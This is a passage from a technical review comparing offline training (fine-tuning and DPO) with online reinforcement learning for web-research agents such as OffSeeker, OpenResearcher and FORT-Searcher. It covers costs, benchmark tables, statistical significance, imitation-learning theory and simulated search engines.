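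A cost comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning should exclude the SFT data, because the GRPO pilot also started from a fine-tuned model. The preference stage, at $235 or more, and the pilot, at $350, are then similar in cost. However, the pilot's 50 steps are a short run, and the original DR Tulu's full run cost around $5,000 in search fees.

The proprietary teachers may well have cost more than the searches. Suppose an average trajectory grew steadily to 40,000 tokens over 12 turns. A model that processes the whole history at each turn would process about 240,000 tokens in total. At an assumed price of $0.25 per million tokens, that is six cents per trajectory, or about $2,000 for all 33,000. The total would be higher with a more expensive model and lower with a discount for text the model had already processed.

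A team pays for fixed data only once. Zhou and colleagues trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and chose their training settings by trying many combinations, without running new searches for training. They also released their questions, trajectories and preference pairs. Ten other groups could use this data without spending anything on searches during training, whereas they would spend $3,500 in total on searches if each repeated the GRPO pilot.

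*OpenSeeker* also released the 11,700 examples used to train its search agent in a single round of SFT. These examples are easy to reuse with a new model because they show successful searches that any model can learn to copy. Preference pairs may lose some of their value, since OffSeeker's pairs record the mistakes of one eight-billion-parameter model, and a newer model may make different ones. Collecting new pairs would mean paying for searches again.

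## How good are agents trained only on fixed trajectories?

OffSeeker correctly answers about half of the text-only GAIA questions and about one in eight BrowseComp questions. Zhou and colleagues tested it after each stage of its offline training. For comparison, they ran WebExplorer-8B, an agent of similar size trained with supervised fine-tuning and then online reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
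|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (text only) | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

More data helped, but with diminishing returns. A version trained on only 2,000 SFT examples scored 19.7 on BrowseComp-ZH, and using all 33,000 raised that to 24.2, or about one point per doubling. Larger models also scored higher, although going from 8B to 14B parameters barely helped on BrowseComp-ZH. After DPO, the 4B, 8B and 14B versions scored 43.7, 51.5 and 54.4 on GAIA. On BrowseComp-ZH they scored 18.7, 26.6 and 27.0, all below WebExplorer-8B's 31.8.

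### Is the gain from DPO real?

DPO raised all six scores, but most of the increases are small compared with the sampling error. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

OffSeeker went from 49 correct answers to 53 on GAIA's text-only subset, which has 103 questions. That gain of four answers is smaller than the standard error of a single score near 50%, which is 4.9 percentage points, or about five questions.

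| Benchmark | Questions | Gain from DPO | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (text only) | 103 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 100 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 289 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The last column is calculated as if the two scores were independent, which probably overstates the error because both versions attempted the same questions. A fairer test uses only the questions where their results differ. In the best case for DPO, it corrected four wrong answers on GAIA and made no correct answers wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would favour DPO one time in 16, or about 6%, so even in this case the gain would not be significant at the usual 5% threshold. The evidence would be weaker if DPO corrected ten answers and made six wrong.

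Zhou and colleagues state that all improvements over baseline models are significant at p < 0.05, but they don't name the test or list the comparisons. The claim is plausible for large gaps, such as OffSeeker's 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH against 15.1 for the online-trained DeepDive-9B. It can't be right for GAIA if each score comes from a single run, because OffSeeker also leads WebExplorer by only four questions there.

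The consistency of the gains is better evidence. If DPO made no difference, all six scores would rise by chance about one time in 64. The 4-billion and 14-billion versions also improved on both benchmarks reported for them, and all ten scores would rise by chance about once in a thousand times. However, two of the ten gains are only one more question answered correctly. The team also tried many combinations of settings, and if it used these benchmarks to choose among them, the gains are somewhat inflated.

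MiroMind (2025) also found a similar effect with MiroThinker v0.1, a family of open agents whose final training stage was DPO. Over eight runs on GAIA's text-only questions, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 44.8 and the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 54.1. The larger model's average before DPO was 51.3, according to the model card. With commercial search tools instead of free ones, DPO raised its average from 54.2 to 57.9.

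MiroMind's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a GAIA score varies from run to run. The best of three runs scored between 1.8 and 4.1 points higher than the average. The best of three random draws is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a single run probably has a standard deviation of three to four points. That is nearly as large as OffSeeker's gain on GAIA. Averaging eight runs reduces it to a little over one point, which makes MiroThinker's gains of 2.8 and 3.7 points more convincing.

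OffSeeker's own scores vary by a similar amount. When Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of context length, OffSeeker scored 56.3 on GAIA at 128,000 tokens, which is five more correct answers than in their main results. They don't explain the difference. DPO probably helps, perhaps by two to four points on GAIA, but a single run can't measure a gain that small.

### A stronger agent from SFT alone

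OpenResearcher, which was trained on searches of a stored collection of web pages, scores much higher than OffSeeker on the benchmarks they share. It is also larger, with about 30 billion parameters, although it uses only about three billion per token. The table compares it with Nemotron-3-Nano, from the same Nvidia family as OpenResearcher's starting model, and with Tongyi DeepResearch, which had further pretraining, SFT and online reinforcement learning.

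| Benchmark | Nemotron-3-Nano | OpenResearcher | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (stored pages) | 20.8 | 54.8 | 44.5 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 26.3 | 43.4 |
| GAIA (text only) | 50.5 | 64.1 | 70.9 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 55.0 | 65.0 | 75.0 |

OpenResearcher beats Tongyi DeepResearch by ten points on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search stored pages, but trails it by 17 on BrowseComp, where they search the live web. This is probably because the BrowseComp-Plus test closely matched OpenResearcher's training. Li and colleagues gave the agent the same three commands it had used in training and a local search engine built on the same text-matching model. Its BrowseComp-Plus score of 54.8 is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do with an unfamiliar search service.

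The live-web scores are more informative and still good. OpenResearcher learned entirely from stored pages, yet it leads Nemotron-3-Nano on BrowseComp by about 10 standard errors. Its leads on GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch are less certain, at about 2 and 1.4 standard errors.

### Is online reinforcement learning "not all you need"?

The title of the OffSeeker paper could mean two things. Both OffSeeker and OpenResearcher support the modest claim that a team can build a useful research agent without online reinforcement learning. OffSeeker also makes the stronger claim that its approach "matches or even exceeds the performance of prominent online RL systems".

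OffSeeker at best ties with WebExplorer-8B. WebExplorer leads on both BrowseComp sets and xbench-DeepSearch, while OffSeeker leads on GAIA, Humanity's Last Exam and WebWalkerQA. The largest gap is WebExplorer's 5.2-point lead on BrowseComp-ZH, about 1.4 standard errors. OffSeeker's lead on Humanity's Last Exam depends on which test of WebExplorer one uses, since the WebSailor-V2 paper by Li and colleagues reports a score of 17.3 instead of 12.4.

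The larger systems that OffSeeker matches are mostly from mid-2025. One is WebSailor-32B, which is four times its size. OffSeeker beats it by 2.3 points on BrowseComp and by 1.1 points, or about three questions, on BrowseComp-ZH, but trails it on GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch. Roughly matching a model that much larger is an achievement, but two newer agents in the same results table are far ahead. On BrowseComp, WebSailor-V2 scores 35.3 and Tongyi DeepResearch 43.4, compared with OffSeeker's 12.8.

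Those leads don't show that online training was responsible. WebSailor-V2 already scored higher than OffSeeker on all five benchmarks they share before its reinforcement learning began. The two agents had different starting models, training data and search tools, any of which could account for much of the gap.

### How much do the other differences matter?

The scores below are for four agents trained from the same Alibaba model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, using SFT alone. They show how much scores can vary without any change in the training method. The first agent is WebSailor-V2 after its SFT stage, and the second is from *OpenSeeker*. *OpenSeeker-v2* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) improved the second agent's training data to produce the third. *PrimeSeeker* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained the fourth on questions that describe people, places or works without naming them, so the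 agent has to identify each one before it can search for the next.

| Agent | SFT examples | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-V2, SFT stage | Not disclosed | 24.4 | 28.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenSeeker | 11,700 | 29.5 | 48.4 | 74.0 |
| PrimeSeeker, SFT stage | About 10,000 | 34.3 | 40.8 | 71.6 |
| OpenSeeker-v2 | 10,600 | 46.0 | 58.1 | 78.0 |

The best and worst BrowseComp scores are almost 22 points apart, which is ten times what OffSeeker gained from DPO. OpenSeeker-v2 even beat Tongyi DeepResearch, by 2.6 points on BrowseComp and 11.4 on BrowseComp-ZH.

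Data probably explains much of this range, but not all of it. Du and colleagues allowed their agent 200 tool calls and a context of 256,000 tokens, while WebSailor-V2 had 100 calls and 128,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues used only 200 questions from each BrowseComp set. The improvements in OpenSeeker-v2 are also hard to separate because the team drew its questions from larger networks of linked sources, gave the agent more tools and removed trajectories with few tool calls, all at once.

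In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of the data. They trained the same model on four sets of 3,000 trajectories, keeping the teacher and search tools the same and changing only the questions. With questions from six existing datasets, the model's BrowseComp score rose from 55.7 to 60.7 as the average search grew from 30 retrieval calls to 100. With their own questions, which also averaged 100 calls, it reached 63.9.

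The new questions avoid shortcuts, such as a single clue that reveals the answer or one page that confirms several clues. In the 100-call set from the older datasets, the answer first appeared after about 11 rounds of searching on average, and much of the search after that was checking or aimless. In the new set, it first appeared after about 19 rounds. Better questions therefore raised scores by up to eight points with no change in the training method.

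Context length can matter more than data. OffSeeker scored 3.5 on BrowseComp-ZH with a context limit of 16,000 tokens and 30.0 with 128,000. WebSailor-V2 scored around 16 on BrowseComp with 32,000 tokens, less than half its score with 128,000.

The agents also get different amounts of help with reading. During tests, OffSeeker's 8B agent relies on DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, to summarise each page it opens and find the relevant passage. WebSailor-V2 uses a 30-billion-parameter summariser, and OpenResearcher reads the pages itself. OffSeeker's teachers were proprietary models, while those of WebSailor-V2 and OpenResearcher were open.

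None of these studies trains one copy of an SFT model with DPO and another with GRPO on the same budget and reports both results. Zhou and colleagues had most of what they needed for this comparison. They ran a GRPO pilot from a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model and tracked its score on a sample of BrowseComp-ZH, but didn't report its results on the six benchmarks alongside those of the DPO version.

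Peng and colleagues trained their SFT model further with GRPO but didn't train a DPO version for comparison. After 64 steps of GRPO with a reward for correct final answers, the model's score rose by 6.7 points on BrowseComp-ZH but fell by 1.5 on BrowseComp and 2.0 on GAIA. A full comparison would need both versions and a definition of an equal budget, since GRPO requires more new searches and DPO can reuse old ones.

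### Where do these agents stand at the end of 2026?

OffSeeker's scores are now far behind, but offline training is still competitive. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, the strongest agents of their size learned by SFT alone, from trajectories that DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | 12.8 | 26.6 | 49.0 |
| OpenSeeker-v2 (30B) | 46.0 | 58.1 | 78.0 |
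| Qwen3.5-4B, without further training | 53.2 | 40.3 | 78.0 |
| FORT-Searcher-4B | 74.4 | 74.6 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without further training | 57.4 | 55.4 | 78.9 |
| FORT-Searcher-9B | 75.2 | 75.6 | 82.7 |
| FORT-Searcher-35B | 83.3 | 83.6 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the teacher | 84.4 | 85.3 | 84.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.2 | 81.7 | 86.3 |

Much of the progress since OffSeeker came from better starting models. Qwen3.5-4B has half as many parameters as OffSeeker and no extra training in web research, yet it scores four times as high on BrowseComp. Training on FORT's trajectories adds another 21 points.

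The search set-up also raises scores. On the two BrowseComp sets, Deng and colleagues used context management, which shortens an agent's history so it can keep searching when its context would otherwise fill up. Without it, FORT training still added 5 to 19 points on BrowseComp, depending on model size. DR Tulu 2, which also started from Qwen3.5-4B, scored 44.6 after reinforcement learning, less than the 53.2 in the table for the untrained model. Scores from different set-ups are therefore weak evidence about which training method is better.

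FORT-Searcher-35B comes within about a point of its teacher's score on BrowseComp. Sang and colleagues had argued that synthetic trajectories can be no better than the model that generated them. That limit may still exist, but it is now very high when the teacher is strong. A student this close to its teacher probably has little left to gain from copying it, so further progress would need a better teacher or a different kind of training.

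"SFT alone" also describes only the final stage. The companies behind the starting models and the teacher had already trained them extensively, probably with a good deal of reinforcement learning. These results show that a team can build a strong search agent without doing online reinforcement learning itself, but not that the same agent could exist if nobody had done any.

### Do fixed trajectories go out of date?

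Fixed trajectories record how the web looked when someone collected them. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tested whether agents that learn from such records can cope when websites change. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate different periods of web design. The articles, products and tasks stayed the same, so only the interface changed.

They then trained Qwen3-4B to imitate a teacher's successful runs. The table gives its success rates on three of the six versions.

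| Training data | Version 1 (oldest) | Version 5 (modern) | Version 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on the oldest version alone barely helped on that version and roughly halved the model's success on the modern one, so training on trajectories from one period can be worse than no training. Training on five versions largely solved this problem, and the model did nearly as well on the sixth, which it had never seen. Even trajectories from the wrong version improved Llama-3.1-8B, because it could hardly do the tasks before training.

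Web-research agents are probably less vulnerable to website redesigns than TimeWarp's agents, which had to find buttons and search boxes. A research agent usually sends a query to a search service and gets back plain text, so a redesign may change little of what it reads. A change to the search tool, such as a new format for results, would be a closer parallel. The experiment also included no online reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained online on one version of the web would adapt better once its weights were fixed.

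For research agents, trajectories may go out of date faster because the teacher models improve. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 30.0% of BrowseComp questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answers 84.4%. Training Qwen3.5-4B, which already answers more than half, on a weaker model's trajectories would probably help little and could even make it worse. The questions should stay useful longer than the trajectories because a newer teacher can attempt them again, provided their answers haven't changed.

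## What does online reinforcement learning add to training on fixed examples?

FORT-Searcher-35B, trained only to imitate recorded searches, came within about a point of its teacher on BrowseComp. But other teams have reported gains of up to 16 points from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. A common explanation for these gains is that a model trained only on good searches doesn't learn to recover from bad ones, so its mistakes compound.

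### How mistakes compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had already proved. Suppose a student copies a teacher on tasks of $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations the teacher encounters, the student picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$. Its expected total cost, $J$, then satisfies

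$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the student's $T$ chances to make a mistake. The other arises because a mistake can take the student somewhere the teacher never went, where it has no examples to copy and may get every remaining step wrong.

The bound improves if the teacher also shows the student what to do in situations that the student reaches itself:

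$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the student's own runs, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. $u$ is small when a mistake is easy to undo, but it can be as large as $T$ when a mistake ruins the rest of the run, in which case the correction doesn't help.

In a 50-step search with an error rate of 1%, plain copying could lose up to $50^2 \times 0.01 = 25$ steps, or half the search. With correction, if each mistake loses one step, the expected loss is at most $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ steps. The bound of 25 is pessimistic, since even a student that never recovers from a mistake would lose only about 11 steps on average. Many of its runs would contain no mistake, and others would go wrong late. At an error rate of 2%, the bound for plain copying reaches 50 steps, the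 whole search.

The square also overstates the problem for web-research agents, which usually get one score for the final answer. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, about 40% of 50-step runs contain a mistake, so accuracy can't fall by more than about 40 points even if every mistake is fatal. Most mistakes aren't fatal. For example, a useless search leaves the web unchanged, and the agent can try another. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) concludes that access to a teacher during training can't improve on plain copying in the worst case, but web research seems far from that case because an agent can usually recover.

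### When copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap between copying and correction is smaller than researchers had thought. Their bound uses rewards instead of costs:

$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{student}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$R$ is the largest possible total reward, which is 1 for an agent with a single right-or-wrong score. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could learn, $n$ is the number of trajectories, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound, so if $|\Pi|$ stays the same, a 50-step search needs no more example trajectories than a five-step one.

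The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. Until the student first departs from the teacher, their runs are identical, so the chance of a departure is the same whether the student or the teacher is acting. A student that rarely departs from the teacher's recorded runs will therefore rarely depart in its own.

This result holds only if training uses the logarithmic loss and the student uses the same parameters at every step, both of which are true of supervised fine-tuning. The teacher also has to be deterministic. If the teacher chooses its actions partly at random, as language models normally do, the guaranteed gap may shrink only with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it would take four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many.

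The hardest condition to meet is that the student must be able to represent the teacher's policy exactly. An eight-billion-parameter model copying one with hundreds of billions probably can't. Foster and colleagues show that, under one common measure of this mismatch, the bound again depends on the length of the task. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) suggests that a better offline method is unlikely to avoid this, because an efficient one is unlikely to improve substantially on next-token prediction in the worst case. It leaves open whether interaction with the teacher would help.

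Experiments by Foster and colleagues fit the theory. Students trained to control a simulated walker and play an Atari game did not do worse relative to their teachers when the tasks were longer. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, longer sequences did make the students worse, apparently because they required a more complex policy. FORT-Searcher's results are also consistent with the theory. The 35-billion-parameter student nearly matched its teacher on BrowseComp, but the 4-billion and 9-billion students trailed it by about ten points.

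Neither bound describes GRPO directly, because both assume that the student learns from a teacher's actions, and both compare its performance with the teacher's. GRPO also trains the model on situations it reaches itself, but without showing it the right action. The model has to find a better action by chance and then receive a reward for it. This is slower, but the teacher's performance doesn't limit the model's.

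### What preference pairs can miss

The preference pairs used for DPO can leave out some of a model's own mistakes. Suppose a model answering the honey question uses the textbook's densities in 50% of its attempts, takes them from a general reference site in 30%, and invents them in 20%. Suppose also that every preference pair contrasts the textbook with the reference site, so none of the pairs includes invented densities. The table shows two ways that training on these pairs could change the model.

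| | Textbook | Reference site | Invented | DPO margin, divided by $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Good outcome | 70% | 10% | 20% | 1.44 |
| Bad outcome | 50% | 5% | 45% | 1.79 |

The bad outcome has the larger margin and therefore the lower loss, even though the model now invents figures nearly half the time. The loss does not penalise this because no pair contains an invented figure. An online method would keep producing attempts with invented figures and penalising them. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) studies this as a problem of coverage, meaning how well the recorded data represent the responses a model might give.

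OffSeeker's pairs came from its own SFT version, so they cover mistakes the model was making when DPO began. But Zhou and colleagues collected them only once, so they can't include habits the model picked up later.

### Comparisons on other language tasks

Researchers have compared online and offline objectives more carefully outside web research. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports that online methods clearly outperform offline ones at training models on preferences. In its experiments, neither data coverage nor data quality convincingly explained the gap by itself. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses was preferable, but worse at writing good responses. A falling DPO loss is therefore weak evidence that an agent searches better.

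This advantage is puzzling, because a model learns nothing new about what people prefer by sampling its own responses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) suggests that the advantage comes from tasks on which judging a response is easier than producing one. A simple judge can be learned from less data than a complex policy, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that this judge would rate highly. Web research seems to be an extreme case, since finding the answer to a BrowseComp question can take a hundred searches, while checking it against a reference takes one short call to a judge model.

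Training may not have to be fully online to get most of the benefit. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline, semi-online and online training on mathematics and instruction following. In semi-online training, the model that generates the responses is updated only periodically to match the one being trained. Semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, and all three far outperformed the offline methods. This suggests that fresh data matter more than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

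These tasks don't involve long chains of searches, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to research agents. Chen and Yuille's customer-service test is closer to research work because it involves tools and many turns. In that test, a version of DPO that compares single actions slightly outscored GRPO without any full rollouts.

### The gains in web research

The developers of several research agents report scores from before and after reinforcement learning. In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) used the same recipe to train agents with 9 and 32 billion parameters from different open models. The report-writing score in the table is an average over four benchmarks.

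| Agent | Test | After SFT | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDive-9B | BrowseComp | 5.6 | 6.3 | +0.7 |
| DeepDive-9B | BrowseComp-ZH | 15.7 | 15.1 | −0.6 |
| DeepDive-32B | BrowseComp | 9.5 | 15.3 | +5.8 |
| DeepDive-32B | BrowseComp-ZH | 23.0 | 29.7 | +6.7 |
| WebSailor-V2 (30B) | BrowseComp | 24.4 | 35.3 | +10.9 |
| WebSailor-V2 (30B) | BrowseComp-ZH | 28.3 | 44.1 | +15.8 |
| DR Tulu (8B) | Report writing | 53.9 | 65.6 | +11.7 |

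WebSailor-V2's gains on the two BrowseComp sets are about six and four times their standard errors, too large to be due to chance. WebSailor-V2 also gained 12.0 points on xbench-DeepSearch, 8.1 on GAIA and 6.7 on Humanity's Last Exam. Both of DeepDive-9B's changes could easily be due to chance.

DR Tulu's gains ranged from 6.4 points on a general research benchmark to 16.0 on one about scientific literature. Its reinforcement learning used only long-answer questions, but its short answers improved too. In an evaluation by Shao and colleagues, its average on three short-answer benchmarks rose from 58.0 to 61.3, mostly because of a 7.1-point gain on WebWalkerQA.

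*MiroThinker* (2025) describes version 1.0 of MiroMind's agent, which was trained with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. The final 30-billion-parameter model scored 8 to 10 points higher on average than its SFT counterpart. A score after DPO could have made this the most useful comparison, but MiroMind doesn't report one, so some of the gain may come from DPO rather than GRPO.

Reinforcement learning made both MiroThinker and DeepDive-32B search for longer. DeepDive-32B clearly beat its supervised fine-tuned version only when it could make at least 16 tool calls. MiroThinker's longer searches coincided with higher accuracy, though MiroMind acknowledges that some of the extra calls were redundant. An agent can also learn to search for longer by imitating examples, as FORT-Searcher did from searches averaging 100 retrieval calls.

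### Why do the gains vary so much?

DeepDive-9B and DeepDive-32B trained on the same questions, so the questions alone can't explain why only the larger model improved. Lu and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have lacked the necessary reasoning ability or overfitted to synthetic data.

The difficulty of the questions may also have mattered. The team kept only questions that GPT-4o, with basic search, had failed four times. If the 9B model solved 2% of its attempts at such questions, 72% of its groups of 16 attempts would contain no success, compared with 19% if it solved 10%. The paper doesn't report these rates.

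A penalty in DeepDive's reward could have made failed groups harmful to training as well as useless. DeepDive subtracts up to 0.1 from the reward if an agent's queries are too similar to one another. When all 16 attempts fail, the penalty still makes their rewards differ slightly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales these differences up to the usual size. Unless the software discards such groups, the model gets a full-strength update for varying its search terms, even though every attempt failed. A model that fails more often would get more of these updates.

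The gain also depends on the training questions. Lu and colleagues made another set of about 3,300 questions, which people wrote with help from OpenAI's o3 to resemble BrowseComp. Training on these questions raised the 32B agent's BrowseComp score from 11.4 to 22.2, a gain of 10.8 points instead of 5.8. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the final score as 20.8.) The gain was probably larger partly because the questions resemble the test.

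The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on how the reward is designed. Shao and colleagues gave an early SFT version of DR Tulu 500 steps of reinforcement learning, changing only the grading criteria between runs. Its average score rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with one general set of criteria for every question, and to 56.7 with criteria written for each question after a web search. Wan and colleagues found that a judge model gave a much better training reward than word overlap. Using the judge model was one of four changes that together raised their seven-billion-parameter agent's score from 61.4% to 71.1% across ten benchmarks, although another of the four affected only how the agent handled errors during testing.

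DR Tulu also improved with longer training, gaining 5.7 points in the first 1,000 steps and another 6.0 in the remaining 3,000. Some benchmark scores that had seemed flat rose later. OffSeeker's 50-step pilot could easily have been too short to show gains like these.

Reinforcement learning adds more when fine-tuning has left more room for improvement. It raised WebSailor-V2's score on BrowseComp-ZH by nearly 16 points, but the final score was still below what OpenSeeker reached from the same Alibaba model with SFT alone. PrimeSeeker had a stronger SFT stage than WebSailor-V2, and its results from GRPO were mixed.

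### New abilities or greater reliability?

Reinforcement learning could teach an agent to answer questions it couldn't answer before, or to be more reliable on questions it sometimes got right. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues compared WebSailor-V2's pass@1 with its pass@3, the share of questions it gets right at least once in three attempts.

On GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, pass@1 rose substantially but pass@3 hardly changed. The SFT version could already answer most of these questions within three tries, and online reinforcement learning made it more likely to succeed on the first. On both BrowseComp sets, pass@1 and pass@3 rose together, which the team takes as evidence that the agent could now solve problems it couldn't before.

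Three attempts are too few to show that. If an agent solves a question with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of solving it within three tries is $1-(1-p)^3$.

| | Chance per attempt | Chance within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easier question, before RL | 50% | 88% |
| Easier question, after RL | 80% | 99% |
| Hard question, before RL | 5% | 14% |
| Hard question, after RL | 30% | 66% |

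On the hard question, pass@3 rises by 52 points even though the agent could already solve it once in twenty tries. Gains like this would produce the pattern in WebSailor-V2's results without any new ability. Li and colleagues note that three attempts may not show the limits of the agent's ability on very hard problems. A better test would give the SFT version perhaps a hundred attempts at each question that only the RL-trained version had solved.

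For someone using the agent, the distinction may not matter much. An agent that finds the right answer once in twenty tries is of little use without a way to identify that answer. But if the gain is mostly in reliability, there are other ways to get it. On a sample of 266 BrowseComp questions, DeepDive-32B scored 12.0% with one attempt and solved 37.6% at least once in eight. Choosing whichever of the eight answers had taken the fewest tool calls raised its score to 24.8%. Reinforcement learning had produced a smaller gain on the same sample, from the SFT version's 7.5% to 12.0%. However, making eight attempts takes about eight times as much computation for every question, while training is done only once.

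### Extra data and computing time

Comparing an agent's scores before and after reinforcement learning doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the second stage also brings new questions and more computing time. DR Tulu used 16,000 trajectories for supervised fine-tuning. Its reinforcement learning stage added about 9,000 questions and used roughly 200 times as many GPU-hours as the fine-tuning. WebSailor-V2 attributes a substantial part of its improvement to generating and selecting new questions throughout training, based on how the agent was doing.

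In DR Tulu's experiments, performance on long reports largely stopped improving after half the SFT data, so adding more trajectories of the same kind probably wouldn't have produced the later gain from reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with random rewards, which did worse than training with real ones. The model therefore learned something from the rewards, beyond any benefit from further training.

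The team might have got a similar gain with less compute by having the SFT model attempt the new questions, then fine-tuning it on its best reports or training it on preference pairs formed from the same attempts. Either experiment would help separate the value of new questions from that of online updates, but none of the four projects reports such a comparison with the same questions and budget.

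The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that comes before it. When Shao and colleagues skipped SFT, reinforcement learning greatly improved the starting model, but the result was still worse than when they first fine-tuned the model on just 5% of their SFT data. DR Tulu 2 was later trained without an SFT stage, so this finding may not apply to newer starting models.

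### Refreshed pairs and corrected searches

Teams can refresh the preference pairs periodically, a middle option between collecting data once and generating rollouts at every step. After some number of updates, the current model attempts a batch of questions, a judge ranks the attempts, and DPO continues on the new pairs. If the model has started inventing densities, some of its new attempts will include them, and the judge can mark those attempts down. This is close to the semi-online training that worked well for Lanchantin and colleagues.

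Each refresh adds search fees because the model has to search again. At the earlier estimate of at least $235 in search fees per set, four sets of OffSeeker's pairs would cost $940 or more, compared with $350 for the GRPO pilot. The advantage of refreshing in batches is mainly practical. A team can collect the attempts in bulk and repeat any that time out before starting the GPUs that update the model. Slow websites then don't hold up updates, and a search outage delays the next batch without corrupting the current one.

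Chen and Yuille refresh their pairs without searching, but only for situations in the teacher's recorded trajectories. If the model's own searches usually go wrong in other situations, this method won't train it to handle them.

Correction by a teacher deals with that problem. Ross and colleagues call their version DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The student attempts a task on its own.
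2. At every point it reached, the teacher gives the action that it would have taken.
3. The student trains on these corrections together with all the earlier data, then tries again.

This method outperformed earlier ones in tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. A research agent could learn the same way. If the student had taken the density of honey from a general reference site, the teacher would read the search so far and write a query for the textbook. The student would then have an example of recovering from its own mistake, which a collection of successful teacher searches might not contain.

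Each correction would cost about as much as having the teacher take that step itself, because the teacher has to read the same history. The team would also pay for the student's searches. The student would get feedback at every step, whereas GRPO gives it one score for the whole run. But the student would still be copying the teacher, so the corrections would do little for a student that already matches it.

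## Can a stored or simulated web replace the live one?

WebSailor-V2 and DR Tulu both improved by practising on the live web. GRPO doesn't require the live web, since a program on a team's own computers can answer the model's searches. Some teams use stored web pages for this, and others use a language model that imitates a search engine.

Training on a stored or simulated web removes the search fees, but it's harder to tell whether an agent trained this way does as well on the live web.

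### The first substitutes

Search-R1 trained its agent to search an old copy of Wikipedia. Searches were free and the same query always returned the same results, but the agent could not open pages and could only practise on questions that Wikipedia answers.

ZeroSearch, which Sun and colleagues released a few months later, used no real documents. They fine-tuned a second language model to act as the search engine and write either useful or useless documents on request. They raised the share of useless ones during training so the agent could learn the basic routine before it had to cope with noise. A commercial search engine doesn't offer this control over document quality. The method needs extra GPU time because the second model has to write every result.

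A bigger drawback is that the results have no real pages behind them. If the agent looked up the density of honey twice, the simulator could give 1.42 grams per cubic centimetre the first time and 1.36 the second, and the agent couldn't open a textbook to check which was right. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *LiteResearcher* that imitating a search engine sacrifices page-level realism.

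### The gap that Wan and colleagues reported

The sim-to-real gap is the accuracy an agent loses by practising on a substitute:

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{live}}(\pi_{\text{live}}) - A_{\text{live}}(\pi_{\text{sub}})$$

Here $A_{\text{live}}$ is accuracy on the live web, $\pi_{\text{live}}$ is an agent trained on the live web, and $\pi_{\text{sub}}$ is one trained on the substitute. Both agents are tested on the live web. A positive gap means training on the substitute gave lower accuracy than training on the live web.

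The DR Tulu 2 paper cites evidence of such a gap from Wan and colleagues, who compared six earlier agents, each with about seven billion parameters, on ten benchmarks.

| Agent | Where it practised | All ten benchmarks | GAIA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | Simulated results | 18.8 | 8.4 | 53.9 |
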